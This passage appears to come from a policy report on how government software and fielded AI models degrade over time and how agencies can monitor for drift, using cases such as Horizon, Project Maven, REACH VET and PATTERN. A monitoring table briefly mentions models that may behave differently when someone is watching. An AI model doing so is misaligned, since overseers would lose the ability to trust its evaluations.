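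ALIS also misses some software failures. When an F-35's sensors and other mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots seldom record them by hand. In 2024, only the contractor's proprietary tools could identify them. The official reliability figures therefore understate how often the software fails, and the government depends on the contractor to find out the true rate.

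The F-35's onboard software has also been delayed. The program planned three test versions of one update, but by late 2025 it had needed at least 13, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026. The update should have reached squadrons in March 2023, but they were still waiting for it two and a half years later. The F-35 received no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. Test crews filed 17 reports of faults in the update that year, many in functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E blamed inadequate testing of how the parts work together and of whether old functions still work after a change.

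The effect of these problems on the number of usable aircraft is less clear. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an aircraft could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, and the share of time it could fly all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to late software, which left new aircraft unable to fly missions when they arrived, and partly to corrosion and scarce parts. The program office blamed itself and the military services for putting buying aircraft ahead of the means to maintain them.

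In June 2025 the office began a recovery plan that calls for an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031, mostly for parts and repairs. The plan does not deal with the technical data that the military would need to repair the jets without the contractors, who own it (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*). Since 2014, GAO has made 46 recommendations about operating and sustaining the F-35, and the department had carried out 14 by March 2026.

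### Civil systems that outlast their programmers

In 2019, GAO examined 65 old federal computer systems and identified the ten most in need of modernization. Those ten were between eight and 51 years old and cost about $337 million a year to run. Several used COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, or assembly language, which is specific to one type of computer. Agencies were finding it harder and more expensive to hire people who knew these languages. Seven of the ten agencies had written plans to modernize, but only two of the plans included milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system.

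GAO repeated the exercise in 2025 and chose 11 systems. Eight used outdated languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and four relied on hardware or software that its makers no longer supported. The federal government was spending more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining existing systems.

The Individual Master File, which holds the tax accounts of individual Americans, dates from the 1960s. The Internal Revenue Service had planned to replace it by 2030, but it suspended some of the necessary work in early 2022, and GAO reported in January 2023 that the completion date was unknown.

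Replacing an old system can also go badly. The Department of Education had processed student aid applications on the same system since the 1970s, and that system was among the ten on the 2019 list. The department launched a new application form and processing system in December 2023. Technical faults delayed aid offers for months, and the department's call center left about three-quarters of calls unanswered in the first five months.

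Even so, an old system can still do what the law requires. Congress changes the tax code almost every year, and the revenue service has kept updating its old software to match. A 60-year-old program can be aligned in the sense used here, but keeping it aligned becomes more expensive and depends on fewer and fewer people who understand it.

### Horizon and the control of evidence

The UK Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon was built by ICL, a computer company that later became part of Fujitsu, and run by Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that the subpostmaster pay, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases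 that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases.

Some of the shortfalls were not real. In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not respond as expected, the subpostmaster kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 cases of the same kind in 88 branches, going back to 2010. Staff had corrected most of them one by one without identifying the common cause.

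A subpostmaster could see the branch's accounts on the Horizon terminal but could not examine the data behind them. Fujitsu held the full record of transactions, and its contract limited how many extracts the Post Office could request each year without paying extra. Fujitsu also kept the log of known errors. Its employees could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. Prosecutors also turned to Fujitsu for witnesses to testify that Horizon was reliable.

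More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which at first resisted handing over the error log. After reviewing the log and other technical records, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions.

The Post Office shares the blame with its supplier, Fujitsu, because some Post Office staff knew about bugs in Horizon and the Post Office chose to prosecute. But Fujitsu had a commercial interest in Horizon's reputation and held most of the evidence of its faults, while the people accused had neither the records nor the expertise to challenge it. An agency that uses a hosted AI model is in a similar position if the vendor keeps the only detailed records of requests, answers and version changes.

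### What good upkeep costs

GAO reported in 2019 that the Department of Defense expected to spend at least $15 billion over five years to sustain the software in its weapons. The real total was probably higher, because the department's cost records were incomplete.

The flight software of the US space shuttle is an example of what careful upkeep can achieve. Charles Fishman described the group that maintained it in a 1996 article for *Fast Company*. The program had about 420,000 lines of code. The three most recent versions had contained one error each, and the 11 most recent had contained 17 in total. Before changing 6,366 lines to add satellite navigation, the group wrote 2,500 pages of specifications. It also recorded every error it found, and for each one asked how the mistake had got past its checks and whether there were others like it.

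The shuttle software group needed about 260 people and $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line of code. NASA was willing to pay because a software error could kill a crew. The group also had advantages that few others have, since it served one customer with a handful of identical vehicles, and the physics of reaching orbit did not change. An enemy that alters its radars, or a legislature that rewrites eligibility rules, would have made the job harder. Still, the group's record shows that long-lived government software doesn't have to decay.

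### Which causes carry over to AI?

The Patriot's most basic problem was that the Army moved it to a new setting and gave it a new target without checking the assumptions behind its design. The same problem applies to AI models, such as a mine detector moved from the Baltic to the Strait of Hormuz. Its developers may not know which assumptions it relies on, because they never wrote them down.

Poor feedback is another problem that carries over from older software to AI. US Patriot units didn't record performance data, ALIS doesn't log restarts, and Horizon's users couldn't see its error log. In each case, people who were responsible for the system or harmed by it lacked information that someone already had or could have collected. AI makes this problem worse because a log of a model's outputs won't show which ones were wrong.

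Governments are also likely to neglect maintenance again, because the neglect comes from how they budget rather than from the technology. A new aircraft is easier to defend in a budget debate than a signal generator in Florida, and money for labeling and test data will have to compete with new purchases in the same way. Vendors' control of model weights also resembles contractors' control of F-35 technical data.

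Updates sometimes break working functions in both older software and AI systems, but this is harder to prevent in AI. GAO could check the Patriot correction by repeating the key calculations. Programmers working on the F-35 can, at least in principle, list the functions that depend on the lines they have changed, but testers of a retrained AI model have no such list.

### Where the analogy breaks down

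Older government software also failed silently, though people often say this is what sets AI apart. The Patriot's crew saw no alarm, and a false shortfall in Horizon looked just like a real one. A better distinction is that the older faults became predictable once someone understood them. An engineer who knew that a Patriot battery had run for 48 hours could calculate its clock error to a ten-thousandth of a second. No formula gives a mine detector's accuracy after 48 days in murkier water, so the Navy has to measure it. A model can also decline gradually and unevenly, with good results on most inputs hiding bad ones on a few.

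AI models are also repaired differently. The Patriot programmers could fix the fault by changing how the software converted time, whereas a faulty model usually needs retraining and another round of tests. But retraining a small model may take hours, while rewriting a 50-year-old tax system has taken decades, so AI could be easier to update than COBOL where good training data are available.

The largest difference from older software is the speed of replacement. The Department of Defense has spent more than six years replacing ALIS, while its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, went from one company's model to three companies' models within nine months. Vendors release new commercial models every few months, so an agency that uses hosted models is less likely to be left with outdated software, but it may have to change models before it has finished testing the current one.

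Old hardware and software will remain a problem in two places. A detector built into a drone or a tank has to run on the computer installed there, which may stay in service for decades. A chatbot that assesses benefit claims needs ordinary software to fetch the records, apply fixed rules and store the decisions, so an agency could replace the model every year and still depend on a 40-year-old database.

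### A record of failures

This evidence doesn't show how often government software goes wrong. GAO's lists contain the 10 or 11 worst systems among 65 or more that agencies had already identified as old. DOT&E's job is to find faults before an enemy does. The Patriot and Horizon received close scrutiny because people died or went to prison. Thousands of routine systems that pay pensions and issue permits on time have attracted no inquiry. The shuttle software is well known because it was so unusual.

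The cases are therefore much better evidence of how systems fail than of how likely a given system is to fail. They can't support a claim that, say, half of fielded AI models will be out of alignment within ten years. But they give an agency reason to ask specific questions about any model it buys, such as who records its mistakes, who owns those records, and who pays for the test equipment after the purchase.

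The record may also understate AI failures, because some may never enter it. Investigators could reconstruct the Dhahran failure because the error was the same every time and they could examine the code. When a hosted model gives bad advice and the vendor later withdraws that version, an investigator may be unable to run it again.

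## How fast do fielded models go wrong?

To find out how fast a model declines, someone has to measure its performance the same way at least twice, a known time apart. Few agencies publish such measurements. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who tested models on later data, military officers who described particular trials, and a few public programs that Congress or outside critics examined closely.

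### Models tested on later data

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated what happens when an organization trains a model once and keeps using it. They took 32 sets of records, covering the weather in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They trained four common types of model on one year of each set, tested them on data from a later date, and repeated this for thousands of randomly chosen dates. For each test they calculated

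$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of training, $dT$ is the model's age, and $MSE$ is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A ratio of 2 means the mean squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41 percent larger.

Performance degraded with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and data. That figure doesn't measure how much worse they got, and it can't be read as the share of all AI models that degrade, because 26 of the 32 data sets covered airports or stocks. Stock prices are also an unfair test for some of the models. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price higher than any in its training year.

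Some models kept almost the same error for several years, even on data that had drifted, while others did well for about a year and then failed abruptly. On one data set, a neural network failed this way while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the median error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so anyone who tracked only typical performance would have missed the problem. Vela and colleagues deliberately left out data with sudden changes, so these results come from fairly stable conditions.

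Other researchers have found a smoother decline. *Dyport*, a benchmark for software that predicts undiscovered links between biomedical concepts, includes a test of models trained on what scientists knew by 2015. Every model's performance declined gradually between 2016 and 2022. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to military work in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for changed conditions. They trained a model on satellite images from before 2013 to recognize how a building or piece of land was used. It was right about 60 percent of the time on other images from those years and 53 percent on images from 2016 onward. In Africa, the worst region, it was right only 32 percent of the time.

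Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from Veterans Affairs hospital admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. After nine years, all seven still ranked patients from low to high risk as well as they had at first, but the risks they gave were too high, largely because the rate of kidney injury had changed. This error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

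Whether those regression models had gone wrong depends on how a hospital used them. A ward that gave extra attention to its ten highest-risk patients would have noticed nothing, since the models still ranked patients in the right order, but one that treated everyone above a 20 percent predicted risk would have given treatment to more and more patients who didn't need it.

### When the place, the weather or the sensor changes

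Military image recognition can lose accuracy much faster, because a unit can move a detector to new surroundings in a day. Katrina Manson's February 2024 report for Bloomberg gives the best-known figures for Project Maven. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy could drop below 30 percent.

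The model's accuracy halved because it snowed, and it presumably recovered when the snow melted, so it makes little sense to express the drop as a decline per year. The figures are also nearly three years old, which makes them a poor guide to the models Maven uses now, and newer public figures are scarce.

A change of sensor can reduce accuracy even more. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at an oblique angle. Testers gave it images from another sensor that showed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was as confident as if it were right 90 percent of the time. An analyst who relied on its confidence scores would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

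Fixing a model can be quick if the right people and data are available. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven when it was first used in 2017, said that more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals were enough to make a new location different from the training videos. The team so set aside the first five days of a deployment to refine the model. Civil agencies can face the same problem without such a team, and FEMA expected this to happen with its storm-damage model.

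### An enemy who adapts

An enemy, unlike snow, will try to fool a detector. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US military trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot's camera system to spot Marines walking around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted toward it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognize people walking, and the Marines found ways around this in less than a day.

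A much-quoted measurement of adaptation in the war in Ukraine concerns a guided shell, not an AI model. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress that the US-made, GPS-guided Excalibur shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jamming. The Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported in 2024 a similar fall, to below 10 percent, but over several months rather than six weeks. It also reported that Ukraine had stopped using the shells.

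An image detector would probably fail more gradually than a guided shell, because jamming can cut off the signal to every shell in an area at once, while decoys, netting and paint have to be made and put in place one vehicle at a time. A detector may also be easier to fix, since a team with fresh images can retrain it, while a shell maker may need new hardware to counter jamming. If an enemy does adapt within weeks or a few months, the Navy's current mine-detector updates are fast enough to keep up, but the old six-month updates would have been too slow.

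### REACH VET, a model that stayed in use for eight years

The best-documented civil case is REACH VET, a program Veterans Affairs launched nationally in 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month its model calculates this risk for about six million patients from their health records. It lists the top 0.1 percent at each facility, and clinicians there review those patients' care and contact them.

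The model was already old by then. According to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the department's researchers developed it from the records of patients who died between October 2008 and September 2011. In their tests, the suicide rate among the 0.1 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk was 30 times the rate among patients overall. They then cut the number of variables from 381 to 61, with similar results.

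Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the model to patients in five months of 2018. The suicide rate in the high-risk group was 19.3 times the rate among other patients. This suggests that the ratio fell by about a third in seven years, but the estimate is imprecise because the high-risk group had only about 17 deaths, an average of 3.4 a month. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 12.0 to 31.3, which is consistent with either a fall of more than half or no fall.

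Harris and colleagues also found that 98.1 percent of the patients who died by suicide were outside the high-risk group. This is a serious limitation but not evidence of aging, because the figure for the 61-variable model was 97.8 percent when that model was new. A list that includes only one patient in a thousand will miss most deaths even if everyone on it is at very high risk. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped build the model, made the same point in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), putting the group's share of suicides at 2 to 3 percent.

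In March 2024 the charity Disabled American Veterans warned of a different weakness. The model, it said, took male veterans as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma (Government Executive, 2024). One in three women tell their Veterans Affairs clinician that they have experienced such trauma, compared with one in 50 men. The news organization The Fuller Project then found that the model counted being a divorced or widowed man as an extra sign of risk, with no equivalent for women.

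The model had left out sexual trauma from the start, so this too was a design flaw. But changes in the population made the flaw more serious. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24 percent between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

The department began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. It includes sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The remedy came 15 months after the charity's warning. An official had told Federal News Network about seven years earlier, about a year after the 2017 launch, that the team was already updating the model.

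The replacement was also built on old data. Its developers used records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The newest of those records were about five and a half years old when the replacement went into use, about the same age as the original model's newest records at its launch. The original's newest training data was almost 14 years old by the time the department replaced it.

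Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the new version as better at identifying cases and equitable across demographic groups. But retraining doesn't always help much. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes refitting the old model for patients involved with the courts or prisons, who have an especially high suicide rate. The refitted model correctly flagged about five more patients a month because it was better at predicting suicide attempts, but it was no better at predicting deaths.

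### What gets recorded, and what the model changes

A model can appear to improve or decline because of the way people record outcomes. Reports from Veterans Affairs facilities identify only about one in three suicides among the department's patients, as McCarthy notes, so researchers use national death records instead. If an analyst compared facility reports from one year with death records from a later one, the number of suicides would seem to triple even if neither the patients nor the model had changed. The national records also take time to arrive. The department's 2024 annual report covered deaths in 2022, so a decline in REACH VET's accuracy could go unmeasured for two years.

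The model also affects the data that people use to judge it. When REACH VET flags a patient, a clinician is supposed to get in touch. If that contact prevents a suicide, the records show a flagged patient who didn't die, which looks like a false alarm. A successful program could thus make its model seem inaccurate. Harris and colleagues think the effect was small here, because an earlier evaluation had linked the program to a 5 percent fall in recorded suicide attempts and no change in deaths. That is too little to explain a drop from 30 to 19.

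The program can also change the model's inputs. It led patients to complete more outpatient appointments, and the model uses recent outpatient visits as one of its variables, so helping a patient can change that patient's next score. GAO found that 72 percent of the model's identifications between February 2017 and June 2021 were of veterans it had already flagged. Officials gave a simpler explanation for these repeats, saying that the model looks back over 24 months of records, which change little from one month to the next.

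SoKAT, a survey-reading tool at Veterans Affairs, never entered production, according to GAO. The department dropped it in January 2023 as poor value rather than because of any decline in performance. An estimate of the rate of drift based on counting withdrawn AI systems would wrongly include cases like this one.

### PATTERN and the yearly check

The federal prison system uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. The score helps determine who can leave prison early. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate the tool every year, and the department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, hires outside consultants to do it.

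Reviewers use a statistic called the AUC to measure how well PATTERN ranks people. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for version 1.3 across several groups of released prisoners, so the tool was performing well by this measure.

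In January 2021 the department nevertheless reported that the reviews had found discrepancies in some of the measures its developers had used to build PATTERN. The consultants and prison bureau staff corrected them that year and produced version 1.3. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 federal prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category. A tool with a good AUC can still put people in the wrong category, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and not on where officials set the cutoff between "low" and "medium".

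PATTERN was revised while it was in use, so its record supports regular checking and correction more than leaving a model alone, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a risk model can last. The checks are also slow. The fourth, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), came out in August 2024.

### Old crime rates and new bail rules

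Crime rates can change a lot during the life of a risk tool. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) followed several groups of children from Chicago into adulthood. They trained a model on the older groups to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. Arrests then became much less common, and the model overestimated the likelihood of arrest by as much as 89 percent for people born in the mid-1990s. The model overestimated arrests for every racial group, and adding more information about each person didn't solve the problem.

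Courts use similar scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Koepke and Robinson (2018) argued in *Danger Ahead* that many of these tools make "zombie predictions", because developers built them using cases from before recent reforms. For example, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates in New York City by 21 percent. If an old tool gives a defendant a 20 percent chance of missing court, the chance with reminders might be closer to 16 percent, and a judge who trusts the tool may jail someone unnecessarily.

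On January 1, 2017, New Jersey largely replaced cash bail with supervised release, and its courts began scoring defendants with the Public Safety Assessment. The tool's developers had built it from older cases in about 300 US jurisdictions, where most courts still relied on bail. The new law changed what happened to defendants after their hearings, but the tool's weights stayed the same.

New Jersey's results don't clearly support the zombie argument. Released defendants attended 92.7 percent of their court dates in 2014 and 89.4 percent in 2017, according to the state's courts. Over the same period, the share of defendants charged with a new serious crime while awaiting trial rose from 12.7 to 13.7 percent. Both figures should have improved if the reforms had made everyone safer to release, but the state was also releasing people it would once have kept in jail, so the two groups aren't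 comparable. Detention limits the evidence further, since a defendant detained because of a high score has no chance to prove the score wrong.

### How a language model becomes outdated

A language model with fixed weights will give much the same kind of answer in five years' time, given the same request and settings. But it learned from text written before a certain date, and the facts, laws and names in that text go out of date one by one. If an official asks which White House memo governs the purchase of AI, a model trained on text up to the end of 2024 will name one that the budget office replaced in April 2025, and the answer will be as fluent as it was when it was correct.

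Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) measured this kind of aging in *Are LLMs Prescient?* They generated questions from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024 and asked a range of models to predict the answers. Over that period, average accuracy fell by about 22 percent on true-or-false questions and 11 percent on multiple-choice ones. Part of the fall probably occurred because the models' training data covered the earlier events, so the models could recall those answers instead of predicting them.

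An agency can reduce the problem by having software look up the current rule and send it to the model with the question. This works well for a fact written down in one place, if the search finds the latest version. It works less well when the model has to combine the new rule with background knowledge from before the change. Dai and colleagues found that giving their models recent news articles often raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined over time.

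It can also be hard to tell how old a model's knowledge is. Vendors usually publish a cutoff date for the training text, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a subject can effectively end much earlier, partly because recent web collections contain many old copies of pages. An agency that needs to know whether a model has learned a particular rule should ask it about that rule rather than rely on the published date.

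### Is there a typical rate?

The cases with usable figures have little in common.

| Case | At first | Later | Interval | Who measured or noticed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney models, Veterans Affairs data | Ranked patients well | Ranked them as well, but some models' risks were too high | 9 years | Researchers | None needed, as this was a study |
| Satellite image model | 60% right | 53% right | At least 3 years | Researchers | None needed, as this was a study |
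| Maven, tanks | About 60% right | Under 30% in snow | Immediate | The military | Not published |
| Air Force missile detector | Good on the original sensor | About 25% right | Immediate | The military | Not published |
| Excalibur shell (not AI) | 70% hits | 6% hits | 6 weeks, or several months | Ukrainian forces | Ukraine stopped using it |
| REACH VET | 30 times the average suicide rate | 19 times, possibly 12 to 31 | About 7 years | Researchers | New version in 2025 |

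One way to see how far apart they are is to assume that performance falls by a constant percentage in each period and to work out how long it takes to halve. If $P_0$ is the performance at the start and $P_1$ the performance after time $t$, the halving time is

$$T = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln(P_0/P_1)}$$

The Excalibur's rate fell from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks, which gives a half-life of about 12 days. REACH VET's figure fell from 30 to 19.3 in seven years, which gives a half-life of 11 years, more than 300 times as long. At the top of its confidence interval, REACH VET didn't decline at all. These results differ too much for an average to describe any of the systems.

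The cases aren't a fair sample, either. Officers tend to talk about surprising failures, journalists look for harm, and nobody has a reason to publish about a model that works steadily for ten years. A survey of all government models might well find more stability than these cases suggest. It might also find more unmeasured failures, because Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department check their tools more thoroughly than most agencies do.

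The evidence supports a rough ranking of causes by how fast they act. A new place, sensor or season can ruin a detector's accuracy on the first day. An enemy needs days to months to find a countermeasure. A change in the law takes effect overnight, though usually with notice. Populations and crime rates usually shift over years, although a pandemic or a reform can change them faster. A yearly review, like the one Congress requires for PATTERN, is therefore reasonable for a prison or hospital model in ordinary times. It would be far too slow for a drone over Ukraine. A detector also needs a test before it moves to a new sea, even if it passed one last week.

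## How can an agency tell that a model has drifted?

To tell whether a model has become worse, an agency needs a baseline, which is a record of how well the model worked when it entered service. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked whether agencies had set baselines, and they wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moved too far from the baseline. Once it has a baseline, an agency can compare new inputs with old ones, watch the model's outputs, check a sample of its answers and collect complaints, though each method misses some kinds of failure.

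### Comparing inputs

An analyst first saves a reference sample, usually the test data or the inputs from the first weeks of service. The analyst then picks features to track, such as the brightness of an image or the age of an applicant, and sorts the values of each feature into bins. Every week, software counts the share of new inputs in each bin and calculates how far the shares have moved. One common measure is the population stability index:

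$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the reference sample in bin $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of the new inputs in that bin. The index is zero if the two shares are equal in every bin. Banks use it to check credit models and often treat a value above 0.25 as a large shift.

In the earlier example of a benefits office, photographs taken with a phone rose from 10 to 60 percent of pay slips, which gives an index of 1.30. An alarm would be justified because the model reads photographs badly, so its overall accuracy fell. But if the model read photographs as well as scans, the index would still be 1.30 and accuracy would not have changed. Conversely, if an enemy hides explosives in crab pots that look the same as before, the index stays at zero while the detector passes every dangerous pot.

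Images contain too many pixels to compare one by one, so analysts often compare the intermediate numbers that a neural network calculates for each image. A similar method can flag a single image that is very unlike the training data, which would let a drone refer a strange object to a sailor instead of guessing what it is.

Tracking many features produces false alarms. If an agency runs a separate weekly test on each of 20 unrelated features, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a week when nothing has changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, describes the alert fatigue that follows.

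Leest and colleagues also explain why a genuine shift can be hard to interpret. In their example, an online shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and visits by younger users suddenly drop. If an advertising campaign has temporarily drawn in older shoppers, the engineers can wait. If a rival's sale has changed how younger customers behave, they need to retrain the model. If a new data format has corrupted the records, they need to repair the data feed. The drift statistic could be identical in all three cases. To work out which one applies, the engineers need error logs, a campaign calendar and market news, but the researchers found that this information is often kept in chat threads and personal notes.

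Automatic retraining can make a misdiagnosis worse. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, a 2021 post from a defense-funded research center, Brower-Sinning pointed out that standard pipelines refit the old model to new data without examining why it had been performing badly. If the cause was a corrupted data feed, the retrained model would learn from the corrupted records.

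### Watching outputs and confidence

Staff can also track what the model produces, such as the share of objects it labels "mine". This is easy, but a change in that share can mean either that the objects have changed or that the model has become less accurate. In the earlier example of label shift, a detector's alarms fell from 135 to about 58 per 1,000 objects because the number of mines had fallen from 100 to 10. The same drop could also have occurred with all 100 mines still there, if the detector had found only about 13 of them and raised false alarms at the same rate as before.

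Confidence scores add some information. If a model's scores are calibrated, then answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and the average score over $n$ answers estimates accuracy without anyone checking a single one:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the confidence in answer $j$. But drift can also ruin the calibration. For the overconfident Air Force missile detector described earlier, this formula would have given an accuracy of 90 percent when the true accuracy was about 25 percent. An agency therefore has good reason to investigate when confidence falls, but should treat steady confidence as only weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

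### Checking a labeled sample

The most direct method is to draw cases at random, have an expert supply the right answers, and count the model's mistakes. The sample has to be random because the cases that reach an expert anyway, such as appeals or low-confidence images, are unusually hard.

Suppose a model was 90 percent accurate when the agency approved it, and the agency wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 85 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when accuracy is still 90 percent, and it wants an 80 percent chance, called the power of the test, of noticing a fall to 85. The number of labeled cases it needs is approximately

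$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the old accuracy and $p_1$ the lower one. The values $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. This gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 0.842 \times 0.357}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 252.2$$

so the agency needs 253 cases. A model that was still 90 percent accurate would get about 25 of them wrong, and one that had fallen to 85 percent would get about 38 wrong. The agency would raise the alarm at 34.

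Detecting a smaller decline takes many more cases, about 950 for a fall to 87.5 percent. The formula treats the original 90 percent as exact. If that figure also came from a sample, the old and new samples would each need about 540 cases to detect the larger decline.

Checking takes much longer when the objects are rare. If the 90 percent is the share of mines that a detector finds, only images containing a mine count toward the 253. When mines appear in 1 percent of images, experts have to check about 25,300 images to find 253 with mines. At ten seconds an image, that takes about 70 hours, close to half of the 160 hours that Cruickshank and Kohtz allowed for monitoring a detector during a training-center visit.

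If experts saved time by looking only at images in which the detector reported a mine, they would never see the mines it missed. A navy could instead lay dummy mines at known positions, so that each pass over one produces a labeled case. This works for known types of mine but is a poor test for new ones.

Overall accuracy can also stay high while a model fails one group. Suppose a benefits model's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent for applicants from one region, who make up 5 percent of the total. Overall accuracy drops by only two points, and an agency would need almost 1,500 random cases to detect that. Two dozen cases from the region would probably reveal the problem, since the model would get about 12 wrong instead of two or three, but the agency would have to think of checking that region separately.

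### Testing every week

Frequent tests find problems sooner and raise more false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$ and the agency runs $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k$$

If an agency tests an unchanged model every week at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93 percent. The agency should expect two or three false alarms a year, and staff who have investigated several may ignore a real one.

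One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the year's tests. Each week's test then has a false-alarm probability of 0.05/52, or about 0.1 percent, and the chance of any false alarm during the year is just under 5 percent. But to keep an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall to 85 percent in any given week, the agency would need about 607 labeled cases a week instead of 253.

That trade-off may be acceptable for a detector that an enemy is trying to fool, but probably not for a hospital or prison model. The open questions that Rao and colleagues list for the field include the right frequency and whether the timing should depend on a calendar or an event, such as a new deployment.

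### Complaints and incidents

Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. A caseworker may notice that a model mishandles seasonal workers long before an analyst thinks to track them as a separate group.

Complaints are poor evidence of how often a model fails. A family that loses its benefits has a reason to appeal, while a family that receives too much may never know or may keep quiet. One workshop participant expected that people would ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Some people may not report a problem because the form takes too long or they don't know that a model was involved. Complaints can even fall as a model gets worse, if its users come to trust it and stop checking its answers.

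An agency also needs to decide who reads the reports and what happens next. Participants told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear where to report bad model behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

### What practitioners find difficult

The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues identified six kinds of monitoring from the participants' comments and the 87 papers. The table gives one difficulty for each.

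| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable right answers to check against |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people understand the system and get good results from it | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
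| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | Models that may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and directives | A complicated and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people broadly | No settled measures of benefit |

A drift alarm mostly detects changes in how well a model functions. An agency that monitors nothing else could miss a model that breaks this year's rules if it is still as accurate as ever under last year's.

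Some gaps affected every kind of monitoring. Participants had no trusted standards for methods or tools, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial products. Companies and agencies share little information about incidents, and outsiders can see little of what happens inside a model. Participants also complained repeatedly about cost and a shortage of experts.

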